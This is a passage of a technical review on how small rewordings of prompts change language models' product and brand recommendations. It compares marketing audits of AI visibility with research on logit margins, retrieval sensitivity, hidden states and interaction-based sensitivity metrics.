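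Jack and colleagues' distinction between cosmetic changes and changes that add constraints is useful for designing an experiment, but many real rewordings are both. For SparkToro's *Why Everyone Prompts AI Differently (Even When They Want the Same Thing)*, the writer asked eight friends to look for a basketball league for their children. One gave a ZIP code, and another wanted a league that would nurture her son's love of the game. The writer's own question asked for clubs or leagues that were "not competitive".

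### Limy's sportswear questions

Limy's *Prompt Sensitivity Report* covers 750 answers from OpenAI, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode to prompts on four sportswear topics, each worded in ten near-identical ways. On average, the brands named for two wordings overlapped by 0.60 to 0.75, more than twice Unusual's 0.288.

That comparison is misleading because Limy's figure compares pools of answers, not single answers. Each pool combines all the answers to one wording, about 19 on average, and the figure compares the full set of brands in one pool with the set in another. If a new word cut a brand's mention rate from 90% to 20%, the brand would still have a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 19 answers. It would almost certainly be in both pools, so the measure would show no change.

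Limy also compared single answers from the same provider, and those figures are much closer to Unusual's design:

| Topic | Pooled answers, different wordings | Single answers, same wording | Single answers, different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Casual sneakers | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Gym and fitness | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sportswear value | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

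When the same prompt was rerun, the similarity between answers was about the same in both companies' data, at 0.48 to 0.66 for Limy and 0.50 to 0.61 for Unusual. Their results differ more on the effect of rewording, which lowered the similarity by about 0.08 on average in Limy's data and by 0.21 to 0.32 in Unusual's.

Limy's comparison is the better designed of the two, because its baseline uses the same questions. But it covers one industry and only 40 wordings, and it has no confidence intervals, so the drop of 0.04 for running shoes could easily be chance. The report ends with advice for teams that work on AI visibility, which suggests Limy has a commercial interest in the subject.

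The order of the brands changed more than which brands appeared. In the most contested topic, five brands took first place across the ten wordings, and the average overlap between the top-three lists fell as low as 0.27. Where one brand dominated a topic, it kept first place under nearly every wording, which is further evidence against Fishkin's view that position is always random.

### Why the studies disagree

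Part of the conflict comes from measuring different things. SparkToro's headphone figures describe the brands that appear most often, while Jaccard similarity counts every brand on the list. If brands appear independently, and brand *i* has a mention rate of *pᵢ*, the similarity between two answers is approximately

*J* ≈ Σ *pᵢ*² / Σ (2*pᵢ* − *pᵢ*²)

An assistant can name the same few brands in most of its answers even when the overlap between two answers is usually low. For example, if four leading brands in a category each appear in two-thirds of answers and 20 others each appear in 10%, an average answer names between four and five brands, and the similarity between two answers is about 0.27.

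Rewording most likely had such different effects in Limy's and Unusual's single-answer comparisons because the companies reworded their questions differently. Limy wrote near-identical versions of each question, while Unusual also turned questions into commands and comparisons. They counted brands differently as well. Limy counted the brands an answer cited, while Unusual counted only the brands that two models agreed the answer recommended. Unusual's figure would therefore fall if a brand went from being recommended to only being mentioned.

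Lists also change less when there are fewer options to choose from. Limy found 16 distinct brands across all the answers about running shoes and 45 for gym and fitness, where the lists were less stable. In SparkToro's study, the assistants named nine Volvo dealerships in the Los Angeles area and more than 200 science fiction novels, and the dealership lists were much more consistent.

But the product category alone doesn't determine stability. Running shoes were Limy's most stable topic, with a rerun similarity of 0.66, while sporting goods were the least stable for Schulte and colleagues, at 0.33. Schulte and colleagues attribute the low figure to the large number of interchangeable running-shoe brands. The two studies used different questions and languages and counted brands differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

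### Well-known and little-known brands

A brand's prominence helps explain why some studies find stability and others find constant change. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, sorted 533 brands into five levels of prominence, mostly using outside lists such as industry rankings. They ran 215 commercial questions about 37,000 times in total. They counted a brand as surfaced if it appeared in the assistant's search queries or results, whether or not the final answer mentioned it.

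| Level (examples) | Relevant runs in which a brand surfaced | Brands that ever surfaced |
|---|---|---|
| Category leaders (Salesforce, HubSpot) | 77% | 100% |
| Established challengers (Pipedrive, Trello) | 60% | 100% |
| Mid-market (Copper, Sentry) | 23% | 88% |
| Specialists (Logz.io, Wrike) | 8% | 52% |
| Regional (Pennylane, BrightPay) | 3% | 48% |

The middle column is for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort with its own search. The last column shows the share of brands that appeared at least once in the whole audit, across every set-up. About half of the little-known brands did, but a typical specialist appeared in 8% of relevant runs.

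Ordinary users would probably see even fewer of these brands. Some runs replaced the assistant's own search tool with one of two outside search engines, and 60% of the specialists that appeared in that comparison appeared only through those engines. Longer conversations did not help much either. In 750 simulated four-turn conversations, the buyer's follow-up questions were mostly about brands the assistant had already named.

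Surfacing also doesn't guarantee a recommendation. Claude Sonnet at high effort recommended the category leaders about 40% of the times they surfaced and the regional brands about 13%. Multiplying these rates by how often each group surfaced suggests that a leader was recommended in roughly 31% of relevant runs and a regional brand in roughly 0.4%. A new word in the question can therefore barely lower a regional brand's rate.

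Rewording may affect mid-market brands most, though no audit has broken down its effect by prominence. The closest evidence comes from Jack and colleagues, who kept the question the same and changed the description of the buyer. The resulting change, measured as one minus the Jaccard similarity, was 0.20 to 0.29 among category leaders and, depending on the model, 0.39 to 0.75 among mid-market brands. On OpenAI's models, however, established challengers changed less than the leaders. The comparison with rewording is also limited because a new buyer description adds information, which a synonym usually doesn't.

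### What an "AI visibility" score measures

Services such as Profound, Otterly and Semrush regularly send AI systems a set of questions and report how often a brand appears in the answers. Jack and colleagues argue that this score mostly reflects the service's arbitrary choice of wording, so customers can't interpret weekly changes in it.

This criticism applies to the level of the score but not to its trend. Suppose a brand appears in 60% of answers to "best CRM" and 20% of answers to "top CRM". A service that asks only the first question would badly overstate the brand's visibility to buyers who type the second. But if the service asks the same question every week, wording can't cause the score to change. With enough runs, a rise from 60% to 75% would be a real change for that wording, although it might not extend to others. The criticism would apply to trends if a service changed its questions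 without telling customers, which is a good reason to ask for the exact prompts.

Forecasts by Żatuchin, whose affiliated company sells a product in this market, support using fixed questions, because patterns of brand mentions on the same question held for weeks. The forecasts don't show that a score for one model applies to another. Their average squared error was 0.026 when Gemini 3.1 Pro's past answers predicted its own new ones, and 0.079 when they predicted those of a smaller Gemini model at around the same time.

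Fishkin now considers mention rates useful if a service uses many wordings and runs each one many times. In the talk, he cites guidance from Gumshoe, which says that running ten prompts once, in seven phrasings each, on seven models gives 490 answers and a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Running the full set 20 times reduces the margin to about 1 point. These figures are close to the margins for 490 and 9,800 independent answers about a brand with a 50% mention rate. They account for chance variation in the answers, but repeating the same phrasings 20 times doesn't show how the models would answer other phrasings.

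More precise measurement would make little difference for many brands. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) looked at combinations of brand, question and assistant, with at least three runs each. In 63.2% of the combinations the brand never appeared, and in 14.3% it always did. Three runs are too few to establish that a brand is never mentioned, because one with a true mention rate of 10% would be absent from all three answers 73% of the time. Still, if a company scores zero on every question, its absence is a bigger problem than whether the prompt says "best" or "top".

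Jack and colleagues prefer to measure clicks, sales and other results, which average over the wordings that real buyers use. This avoids having to choose prompts, but it is often hard to tell whether an AI answer led to a sale. They have a commercial reason to criticise mention tracking, because Unusual promotes a broader approach to marketing through AI.

Other companies have the opposite interest. Gumshoe benefits from the conclusion that tracking works if a service collects enough answers. Fishkin says he expected to find that tracking was pointless, which makes his change of mind more credible, but SparkToro also has a stake. SparkToro's *Uncover the AI Prompt Topics Your Audience is Using* describes a feature, launched the night before his talk, that estimates which topics an audience asks AI systems about. Some of the press coverage also comes from a company in the market. Search Engine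 Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, which reported the SparkToro results, discloses that Semrush owns the site.

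## How a small shift in probability removes a product from a list

A new word in a prompt often changes the model's probabilities only slightly, but even a slight change can replace one product name with another in the list shoppers see.

### The half-margin rule

The leading token is certain to keep its lead if every logit moves by less than half the margin, the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, state the condition as

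*|Δzᵢ| < μ / 2 for every token i*

where *Δzᵢ* is the change in token *i*'s logit and *μ* is the margin. The worst case is that the leader falls while the runner-up rises. If the leader starts at *z₁*, it ends above *z₁ − μ/2*. The runner-up starts at *z₁ − μ* and rises by less than *μ/2*, so it ends below *z₁ − μ/2* and cannot overtake. Every other token starts no higher than the runner-up, so none of them can either. In the earlier toy example, brand A led brand B by 1.15, so A stays first if every logit moves by less than 0.575.

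Larger shifts in the logits don't always change the leader. If an edit raises every logit by 5, the gaps between them stay the same, and so do the probabilities. A rival overtakes the leader only if it gains more on the leader than the original gap between their logits.

Suppose two pairs of headphones, X and Y, are the only serious candidates for first place, with logits of 2.0 and 1.9. A synonym swap lowers X to 1.9 and raises Y to 2.0. Each logit has moved by 0.1, which is twice the safe limit of 0.05, and the gap has reversed. The effect on X depends on the temperature:

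| Temperature | Chance that X comes first, before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46 |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | 100 |

The edit is the same in every row. At temperature 1, a researcher would need about 1,570 answers to each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Under greedy decoding, one answer to each wording shows a complete reversal every time. That reversal is real, but it shows only that the gap changed sign. Greedy decoding can also hide a large shift. If an edit cuts X's lead from 3 to 0.1, X's probability at temperature 1 falls from 95.3% to 52.5%, but the greedy answer is still X.

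Comparing one sampled answer per wording is even less informative. At temperature 1, the answers to the two wordings would name different headphones 50.1% of the time, but two answers would differ 49.9% of the time even without a change in the original wording, so an apparent reversal would be almost entirely due to chance.

### How often the margin is small

Rounding errors can directly test how much the margin matters, because they change the logits without changing the prompt. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) ran a small Qwen3 model with greedy decoding, using several methods that would give the same results in exact arithmetic but round numbers differently. Processing prompts in batches of four instead of one at a time changed 69% of 150 answers, each up to 128 tokens long. Padding the prompts with filler changed 68%, and checking several guessed tokens at once changed 60%. Repeating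 the original method changed none of 60 answers.

In all 296 answers that changed across these three comparisons, the first different token came where the margin was 0.375 or less. Only 10.9% of all positions had margins that small. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) reports a similar test in which answers first diverged at 47 distinct points, all with margins of 0.023 or less, compared with a median of 3.0 across all positions. A new word can probably move the logits much further than rounding does, and so reverse wider margins.

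The number of choices that a disturbance changes therefore depends on how many are close to a tie. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives an approximation for small disturbances:

*share of greedy choices that change ≈ ρ · m / 2*

Here *m* is the average size of the change in the margin between the top two tokens, and *ρ* is the density of near-tied choices per unit of margin. The formula divides by two because only about half of the changes narrow the margin. If 4% of choices have a margin below 0.1, then *ρ* is about 0.4, and a disturbance that changes the margin by an average of 0.1 should change about 2% of choices.

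Felicio also compared 19 open models with 802 copies altered by compression and other methods. The share of greedy choices that changed was typically 1.05 times the average share of probability that moved between tokens, so an alteration that moves 5% of the probability changes about 5% of greedy choices. The edit in the headphones example also moved 5% of the probability, but that example had only one choice, and the edit reversed it. Over many choices, the average stays low because most margins are wide enough to keep the choice the same. This is one way synonym swaps could have small average effects and very large maximum ones.

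The evidence comes from altered models rather than altered prompts. The explanation also assumes that disturbances behave like random noise, and a word that consistently favours one brand would violate that assumption.

### Cut-offs and compounding

A small shift in probability can have a large effect on a list because the list stops after a set number of products. If an edit to the prompt swaps the products in third and fourth place, a list of four still contains the same products, but a list of three loses one and gains another. The Jaccard similarity between the lists before and after the edit is then 0.5 instead of 1. The shift in the model's probabilities may be equally small in both cases.

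Sampling rules such as top-p have a similar cutoff. In the four-brand example, with a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 0.9, brands A, B and C can all come first, and C does so 14.5% of the time. Suppose an edit raises A's logit from 2.5 to 3.2 and leaves the others unchanged. A and B now have just over 90% of the probability combined, so the rule excludes C from first place, although the model could still name it further down. Without the rule, C's chance of coming first would have fallen from 14.2% to 8.6%.

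Each name the model writes becomes part of the prompt for the next one. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) calls the text that follows the first different token a "cascade" and measures its length as the number of tokens left to write. By the same logic, a change to the second name in a list of ten could alter the eight names below it, while a change to the ninth could alter only the last. The later text can still overlap with the original. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, about two-thirds of the answers that diverged went on to share a run of eight tokens with the original. A product list might likewise return to the same brands in a different order.

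Suppose each of the ten places in a list has a 90% chance of keeping its product after an edit. If the places change independently, the whole list stays the same only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), even though nine of the ten places stay the same on average.

The places in a real list are not independent. A model rarely lists a product twice, so a product that moves from third to fifth must displace whatever was fifth. A word that shifts the model towards cheaper brands could affect all ten places together. When changes cluster like this, more lists stay the same and the others change in more places. If each place has a 90% chance of staying the same, the share of lists that stay the same could be anywhere from 0%, if exactly one place changed in every list, to 90%, if the ten places only ever changed together. The 35% figure holds without independence if the 90% is each place's chance of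 staying the same when every place above it has stayed the same.

In ordinary text, the risk of divergence accumulates as the answer gets longer. When Khan and R had the model check several guessed tokens at once, 32% of answers had diverged by the 64th token and 60% by the 128th. A constant risk per token would have given 54% by the 128th, so the simple calculation is roughly right here, though slightly low.

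Liu, Xie and colleagues made a tiny change to a small model's weights during training, using settings designed to limit the effect. After 200 more training steps, 0.83% of the model's next-token choices differed from those of an unchanged copy. If each token had an independent 0.83% chance of differing, 59% of 64-token answers would have stayed identical, but 88% did. The differences may cluster in certain answers, but the two measurements used different texts, so clustering may explain only part of the gap.

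Pointwise rerankers avoid this compounding, but they still have a cut-off if the shopper sees only the top few results.

### When the search changes first

If an assistant searches the web, a new word in the prompt can change which pages the search returns and so remove a product before the model ranks anything. If the search returns five pages, a page that slips from fifth to sixth is left out, along with any product that only that page mentions. The model could still recall the product from training, but none of the returned pages would recommend it.

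The wording can also affect whether the assistant searches. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had people write two new versions of each of 600 factual questions. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents found by a search.) In up to 55% of cases, the rewrites changed whether one 32-billion-parameter model chose to search.

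Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested the search step and the model separately and together. They combined four search methods with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to make 12 systems. They altered questions from three collections in five ways: adding redundant detail, making the tone more formal, making the question vaguer, putting typing errors in 10% of the words, and putting them in 25%. For example, the vaguer version of "when does the cannes film festival take place" was "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?"

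A more formal tone affected the search results least, and the heavier typing errors generally worsened them most. Search methods that compare numerical representations of meaning handled redundant detail better than keyword search did, but handled typing errors worse.

Perçin and colleagues tested the models separately by asking the questions once with no documents and once with only the correct documents. They then correlated the change in each component's performance with the change in the whole system's performance. The table gives the results for one search method paired with Llama 3.1 8B.

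| Change to the question | General questions: search | General questions: model with correct documents | Biomedical questions: search | Biomedical questions: model with correct documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant detail | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Formal tone | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Vagueness | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Typing errors, 10% | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Typing errors, 25% | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

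On general questions, the system's performance correlated more strongly with the search step's performance than with the model's for every kind of change. On biomedical questions, it correlated more strongly with the model's, except when there were typing errors. All the correlations were modest, and the largest, 0.40, accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the system's results. The results show that both components affect performance, but they don't measure how much each contributes to a changed product list, because the questions had known answers and the systems had no reranker.

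Separating the two causes requires a test that keeps the documents fixed and rewords only the question. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes such a test with Llama 3.1 8B, on six sets of questions. Paraphrases of the same question fetched document sets with an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.27 to 0.52. When every paraphrase came with the documents fetched for the original question, the answers' agreement score rose by 9 to 22 points, but only to 68 to 88 out of 100. The model decoded deterministically, so the remaining disagreement can't come from sampling and is probably due mostly to the model's sensitivity to wording.

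In a shopping version of the test, a researcher would give the model the question "top CRM" with the pages fetched for "best CRM", then the question "best CRM" with the pages fetched for "top CRM". If the list changes when the pages are swapped but not when the question is reworded, the search step is responsible. Each combination needs several runs, and each search needs repeating, because Jack and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.40 to 0.74 between the web domains fetched for identical prompts.

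Jack and colleagues attribute much of the effect of rewording to the search step, but they did not run this test. They say that Claude Sonnet at high effort had the most stable search results and also the most stable recommendations. Their figures contradict the second claim. Raising the effort increased the similarity between fetched domains from 0.63 to 0.74, but the similarity between recommendations fell from 0.61 to 0.59.

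### Measuring how much disturbance a prediction can bear

The margin describes the logits, but a prompt affects them through *h*, the list of numbers into which the network condenses the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a measure of how far *h* can move before the model's prediction changes significantly. They call it the Token Constraint Bound:

*δ = ε / √( Σᵢ pᵢ² ‖wᵢ − w̄‖² )*

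Here *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*, *wᵢ* is the list of numbers that the model multiplies by *h* to get that token's logit, and *w̄* is the average of those lists, weighted by probability. The double bars denote distance. The square root measures how strongly the probabilities respond to small movements in *h*, and *ε* is the largest change in the probabilities that the user will tolerate. A higher *δ* means *h* can move further.

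The measure limits the change in the whole set of probabilities, but the leading product can change within that limit. In the headphones example, let *d* be the distance between the two tokens' lists of numbers. With *ε* set to 1, as in the paper's experiments, *δ* is about 2.8/*d*. But *h* needs to move only 0.1/*d*, in the right direction, to make the two products equally likely. The measure therefore suggests that the prediction is stable under a disturbance about 28 times as large as the one needed to reverse it.

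A smaller *ε* would correct the scale in this example. Liu, Wang and colleagues mainly use the measure to compare prompts, where the scale doesn't matter, but these comparisons can also mislead. Across 309 varied prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, *δ* had a correlation of 0.95 with how evenly the model spread its probability over tokens, and −0.40 with the margin. Among 360 prompts on which the model was confident, *δ*'s correlation with the margin was 0.62. A model may spread its probability over many brands when answering an open question about products, so the prompt could get a high stability score even though the leading brand is easy to displace.

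For rankings, a more direct measure is the shortest distance that *h* must move to bring a rival level with the leader:

*the smallest value of (z₁ − zⱼ) / ‖w₁ − wⱼ‖ over all rivals j*

This follows from the formula for the logits and gives 0.1/*d* for the headphones. Like the Token Constraint Bound, it covers only the next token, and computing it requires access to the model's weights. It also doesn't show how far or in which direction a particular synonym would move *h*.

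A stable prediction can also be wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to one arithmetic problem, that the worker works seven days a week. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, while *δ* rose from 8.2 to 47.0.

### Which products are most exposed

Under this theory, lists should be least stable in contested categories, where many products have similar scores and a small shift can reorder several of them. A dominant brand scores well above the others, so it should usually keep its place. This fits Limy's audit, in which a brand that dominated its topic stayed first under nearly every wording.

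Lesser-known products should be less stable than leaders because more of them sit near a cut-off, either in the search results or at the end of the list. But a product far below every cut-off is also stable, because it is absent whatever the wording. The size of the change also depends on the product's starting probability. If its logit rises by 0.1 while the others stay the same, a 50% chance of being the next name becomes 52.5%, and a 5% chance becomes 5.5%. The less likely product gains only half a percentage point, but that is a tenth of its original chance.

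The largest changes in percentage points should therefore be among products that appear in only some answers. In many categories these will be mid-sized brands, which fits Unusual's results for different buyer descriptions.

Near-ties also make lists vary between reruns, so a fair test has to compare each category with its own rerun baseline. In Limy's data, rewording lowered the similarity between answers by 0.10 in the topic with the least stable reruns and by 0.04 in the topic with the most stable. Wording may therefore matter more in contested categories, but Limy covered only four topics, too few to confirm this.

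## Measurements inside models of what rewording changes

The margin between two products determines whether a shift in the logits changes their order, but it does not explain why a near-synonym shifts the logits. With an open model, researchers can look for the cause by recording the numbers the model computes between reading the prompt and scoring the next token.

### Hidden states

A language model first converts each token in the prompt into a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates the lists, with each layer updating every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. These lists are the model's hidden states. Qwen2.5 7B, a mid-sized open model, has 28 layers, and each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers.

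The last token's hidden state matters most for prediction because it is the only one that can contain information from the whole prompt. After the final layer, it becomes the list *h* from which the model computes every logit.

A hidden state is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers can measure the distance between the points for two wordings of a question. If both wordings end with the same token, the two points start in the same place and separate as the layers bring in information from the words that differ.

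### A limit on the effect of rewording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use this distance to limit how much a rewording can change the probability of a token:

*|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log p(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖*

Here *y* is a possible next token, *h₀* and *h₁* are the hidden states for the two prompts at some layer, and *‖h₁ − h₀‖* is the distance between them. Each entry of the gradient, *∇ log p*, is the rate at which the token's log probability changes as one number in the hidden state changes. The gradient's length is the rate of change in the steepest direction.

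Someone who walks 100 metres on a hillside with a slope of 1 in 10 can climb at most about 10 metres, by heading straight uphill, and will not climb at all by walking across the slope. Similarly, the change in log probability is the gradient's length times the distance moved times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of movement. Because a cosine is never more than 1, the change cannot exceed the gradient's length times the distance. This first-order calculation assumes that the slope stays the same along the way.

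Liu and Chu tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests and put each question into 12 templates, with introductions such as "Please answer the following question". The token *y* was the letter of the correct answer. In Llama 3.2 3B, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from near 0 to about 70 across the layers. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this growth, so the limit rose. The limit trended upward in all 11 models.

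Liu and Chu trained an image classifier for comparison, and it moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models instead move prompts that share a meaning farther apart, and that the resulting high limit explains why rewording changes the models' answers.

They also compared types of edit, changing up to three words or characters at a time. In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms, which the paper calls paraphrases although each edit replaced only individual words. They argue that this is because a typing error breaks a word into different tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. The order fits Lacalamita's film requests, in which typing errors had much larger effects than changes in grammar.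 The results for the template are less clear. The main text reports that shifting the template's tokens out of position moves the hidden state further than replacing one word with a synonym, but an appendix reports the reverse for every model.

Another test compared how much of the variation in logits came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in nine of the 11 models. Some of the template's effect is to be expected, because some templates end with "Answer:" and others end with the last answer option. A letter is the natural next token after "Answer:", while a line break may be more natural after an option. A template can also raise the logits of all four letters equally, which adds to the variation without changing the answer.

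### Why distance is a weak explanation

A high limit allows a large change but does not make one likely. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a step in a random direction typically changes the log probability by about 1/55 of the limit, because nearly all of the step is perpendicular to the direction in which the log probability changes fastest. Rewording does not move hidden states at random, so the true fraction could be quite different, and it can't be calculated from the limit alone.

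The rise in the limit across layers adds little information. The limit applies to the difference between a token's log probabilities under two prompts, and that difference is the same whichever layer a researcher uses to calculate the limit. A higher limit in a later layer is therefore just a looser limit on the same number.

The first-order assumption is also doubtful. Liu and Chu justify it by saying that prompts with the same meaning lie close together, yet their main finding is that these prompts end up far apart. Suppose the correct answer leads its only rival by 3 in logits, and a rewording turns that lead into a deficit of 3. Extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a fall of 0.28 in the log probability, but the actual fall is 3.0. Over distances like this, the formula may not be a limit. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and plan to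 add higher-order terms.

Even the growth in distance is hard to interpret, because hidden states get longer as they pass through the layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that their length often grows by several orders of magnitude. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that later layers need larger outputs to have much effect on that total. For two hidden states of equal length, the distance is

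*distance = length × √(2 − 2 cos θ)*

where *θ* is the angle between them. If the cosine stays at 0.9 while the length grows from 1 to 150, the distance rises from 0.45 to 67, even though the two states are just as similar in direction as before. Liu and Chu rescaled the image classifier's vectors to the same length before measuring distances, but apparently not the language models' hidden states, so the contrast between the two is not a fair one. The limit itself is less affected, because a longer hidden state generally has a smaller gradient.

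Some evidence also suggests that language models group text by meaning. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They took about 2,000 sentences and a paraphrase of each, then tested whether sentences with similar hidden states had paraphrases with similar hidden states. Their score is 1 when the nearest neighbours match and 0 when they are unrelated. It was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer. Two smaller models showed the same pattern.

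This score is unaffected by the overall length of the hidden states or by any shift that applies equally to every paraphrase. A new template could therefore still move all questions in the same direction, as Liu and Chu's measurements might suggest. But the result is hard to reconcile with their broader claim that language models do not cluster inputs with the same meaning.

### Swapping one prompt's hidden state for another's

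Liu and Chu's strongest evidence is an intervention experiment in an appendix. They ran a model on one wording, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the state from a second wording, and let the remaining layers run. They compared the resulting log probability of the correct answer with the one the model gives when run on the second wording. The table gives their average gaps for Qwen1.5 4B on ARC-Challenge, each also converted into a ratio of probabilities.

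| Where they replaced the hidden state | Gap in log probability | Ratio of probabilities | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12.1 | – |
| A quarter of the way through the layers | 1.66 | 5.3 | 33% |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 | 57% |
| Three-quarters of the way | 0.73 | 2.1 | 71% |

The replacement reduced the gap in all 11 models on all four tests, and reduced it more in the deeper layers. This is causal evidence that differences in the hidden states lead to differences in the output, and it does not depend on the first-order formula.

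Some of the reduction is inevitable, however. Replacing the last token's hidden state after the final layer would remove the gap completely in any model, even for two unrelated prompts, because the logits depend only on that state. We should therefore expect a larger reduction in deeper layers. The figures are more useful for showing where the wording has its effect. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers already removes about a third of the gap. The rest presumably comes from the earlier tokens, whose hidden states still reflect the first wording and are available to later layers.

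The intervention also can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of direction, because replacing a hidden state removes both differences. A better test would move the state by the same distance in a random direction. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) included a control of this kind in a study of physics problems. The study used 155 sets of four prompts, most of which differed only in an irrelevant number. In one set, about kinetic energy, the floor area of a laboratory rose from 10 to 80 square metres. Qwen2.5 7B gave the right answer every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8.

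For 20 sets with strong effects, Mishra and colleagues disabled four attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens. This more than cancelled the fall in probability, while random changes of equal size at the same layer removed only about 2% of the fall. The size of a change to a hidden state is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the answer, at least in this model. Disabling heads in the same way had no reliable effect in a Llama model or a DeepSeek model, so the study did not find a component that causes sensitivity in language models generally.

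### Interactions between words

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) break a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from individual words and combinations of words, then measure how these contributions change when the prompt template changes.

Their example is "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. To find the joint effect of the two words, they hide words from the model by replacing them with a placeholder token. If *v* is the model's score, the interaction between the words is

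*I = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)*

Suppose the score for "beginner" is 0 with neither word, 0.2 with only "green", 0.1 with only "hand" and 2.0 with both. The interaction is 1.7, so most of the score comes from the combination. The same method works for larger groups of words. A text of *n* words requires 2ⁿ versions, so ten words need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million.

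The interactions add up exactly to the model's score, but this is a mathematical identity that holds for any function, so it doesn't show that the model reasons in these pieces. Qin and colleagues present it as a guarantee that the method is faithful to the model. Their finding that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce the score is better support for that claim.

For an interaction with effect *I* under one template and *I′* under another, they measure the change as

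*|I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|) / 2)*

Their metric, interaction-based prompt sensitivity (IPS), averages this over the important interactions, the questions and the pairs of templates. An interaction that stays the same scores 0, one that triples scores 1, and one that changes sign scores 2, the maximum. A small interaction that changes sign scores the same as a large one that does, although the metric excludes interactions that are weak under both templates.

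In one question, "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?", changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made a model switch from the right answer to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Even in case studies where a model gave the same answer under both templates, 60% to 80% of the important interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. The answer can stay the same because positive and negative changes cancel in the total. Qin and colleagues treat these changes as hidden instability. Models with higher IPS tended to give less consistent answers across templates, which supports using IPS to compare models. It is less clear that a changed interaction matters when the answer stays the same.

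### Four factors that reduce sensitivity

Qin and colleagues applied the metric to 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, using templates that differed only in capitals and punctuation. Scores ranged from 1.268 to 1.752. Three features of models went with lower scores, as these pairs illustrate:

| Feature | More sensitive model | Less sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Further training to follow instructions | Llama 3 8B, base version: 1.655 | Llama 3 8B Instruct: 1.473 |
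| Larger size | Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct: 1.684 | Qwen2.5 72B Instruct: 1.268 |
| Use of all parameters for every token | Qwen3 30B Instruct, which uses 3B per token: 1.580 | Qwen3 4B Instruct: 1.483 |

The last row compares a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, with a dense model, which uses them all. Qin and colleagues suggest that a new template may send the same question through different parts of a mixture-of-experts model, but they did not trace which parts it went through. The dense model scored lower in all four pairs, including those matched by the number of parameters in use.

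The fourth factor was adding worked examples to the prompt. The first example usually produced most of the improvement. However, the prompts with examples also included an instruction to choose the single best answer and reply with its letter. The printed templates without examples lack this instruction, so some of the improvement could come from it.

The benefit of size conflicts with the findings of Kostić and colleagues, who saw larger models lose more points on MMLU when synonyms replaced words in the questions, though the two studies changed different text and measured different things. Qin and colleagues repeated their tests with paraphrases and open-ended instructions, mainly on Llama 2 models, and found the same four factors. Their results are therefore reasonable evidence that larger models have steadier interactions, but not that any particular large model will give steady answers.

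All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among few words. Interactions among many words were the least stable to begin with and improved little. This may be partly because they combine more scores: an interaction between two words combines four, while one among ten words combines 1,024. If a new template shifted every score by a small, independent amount, the typical error would be 16 times as large for the ten-word interaction. The researchers' method includes a step that favours fewer, larger interactions, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

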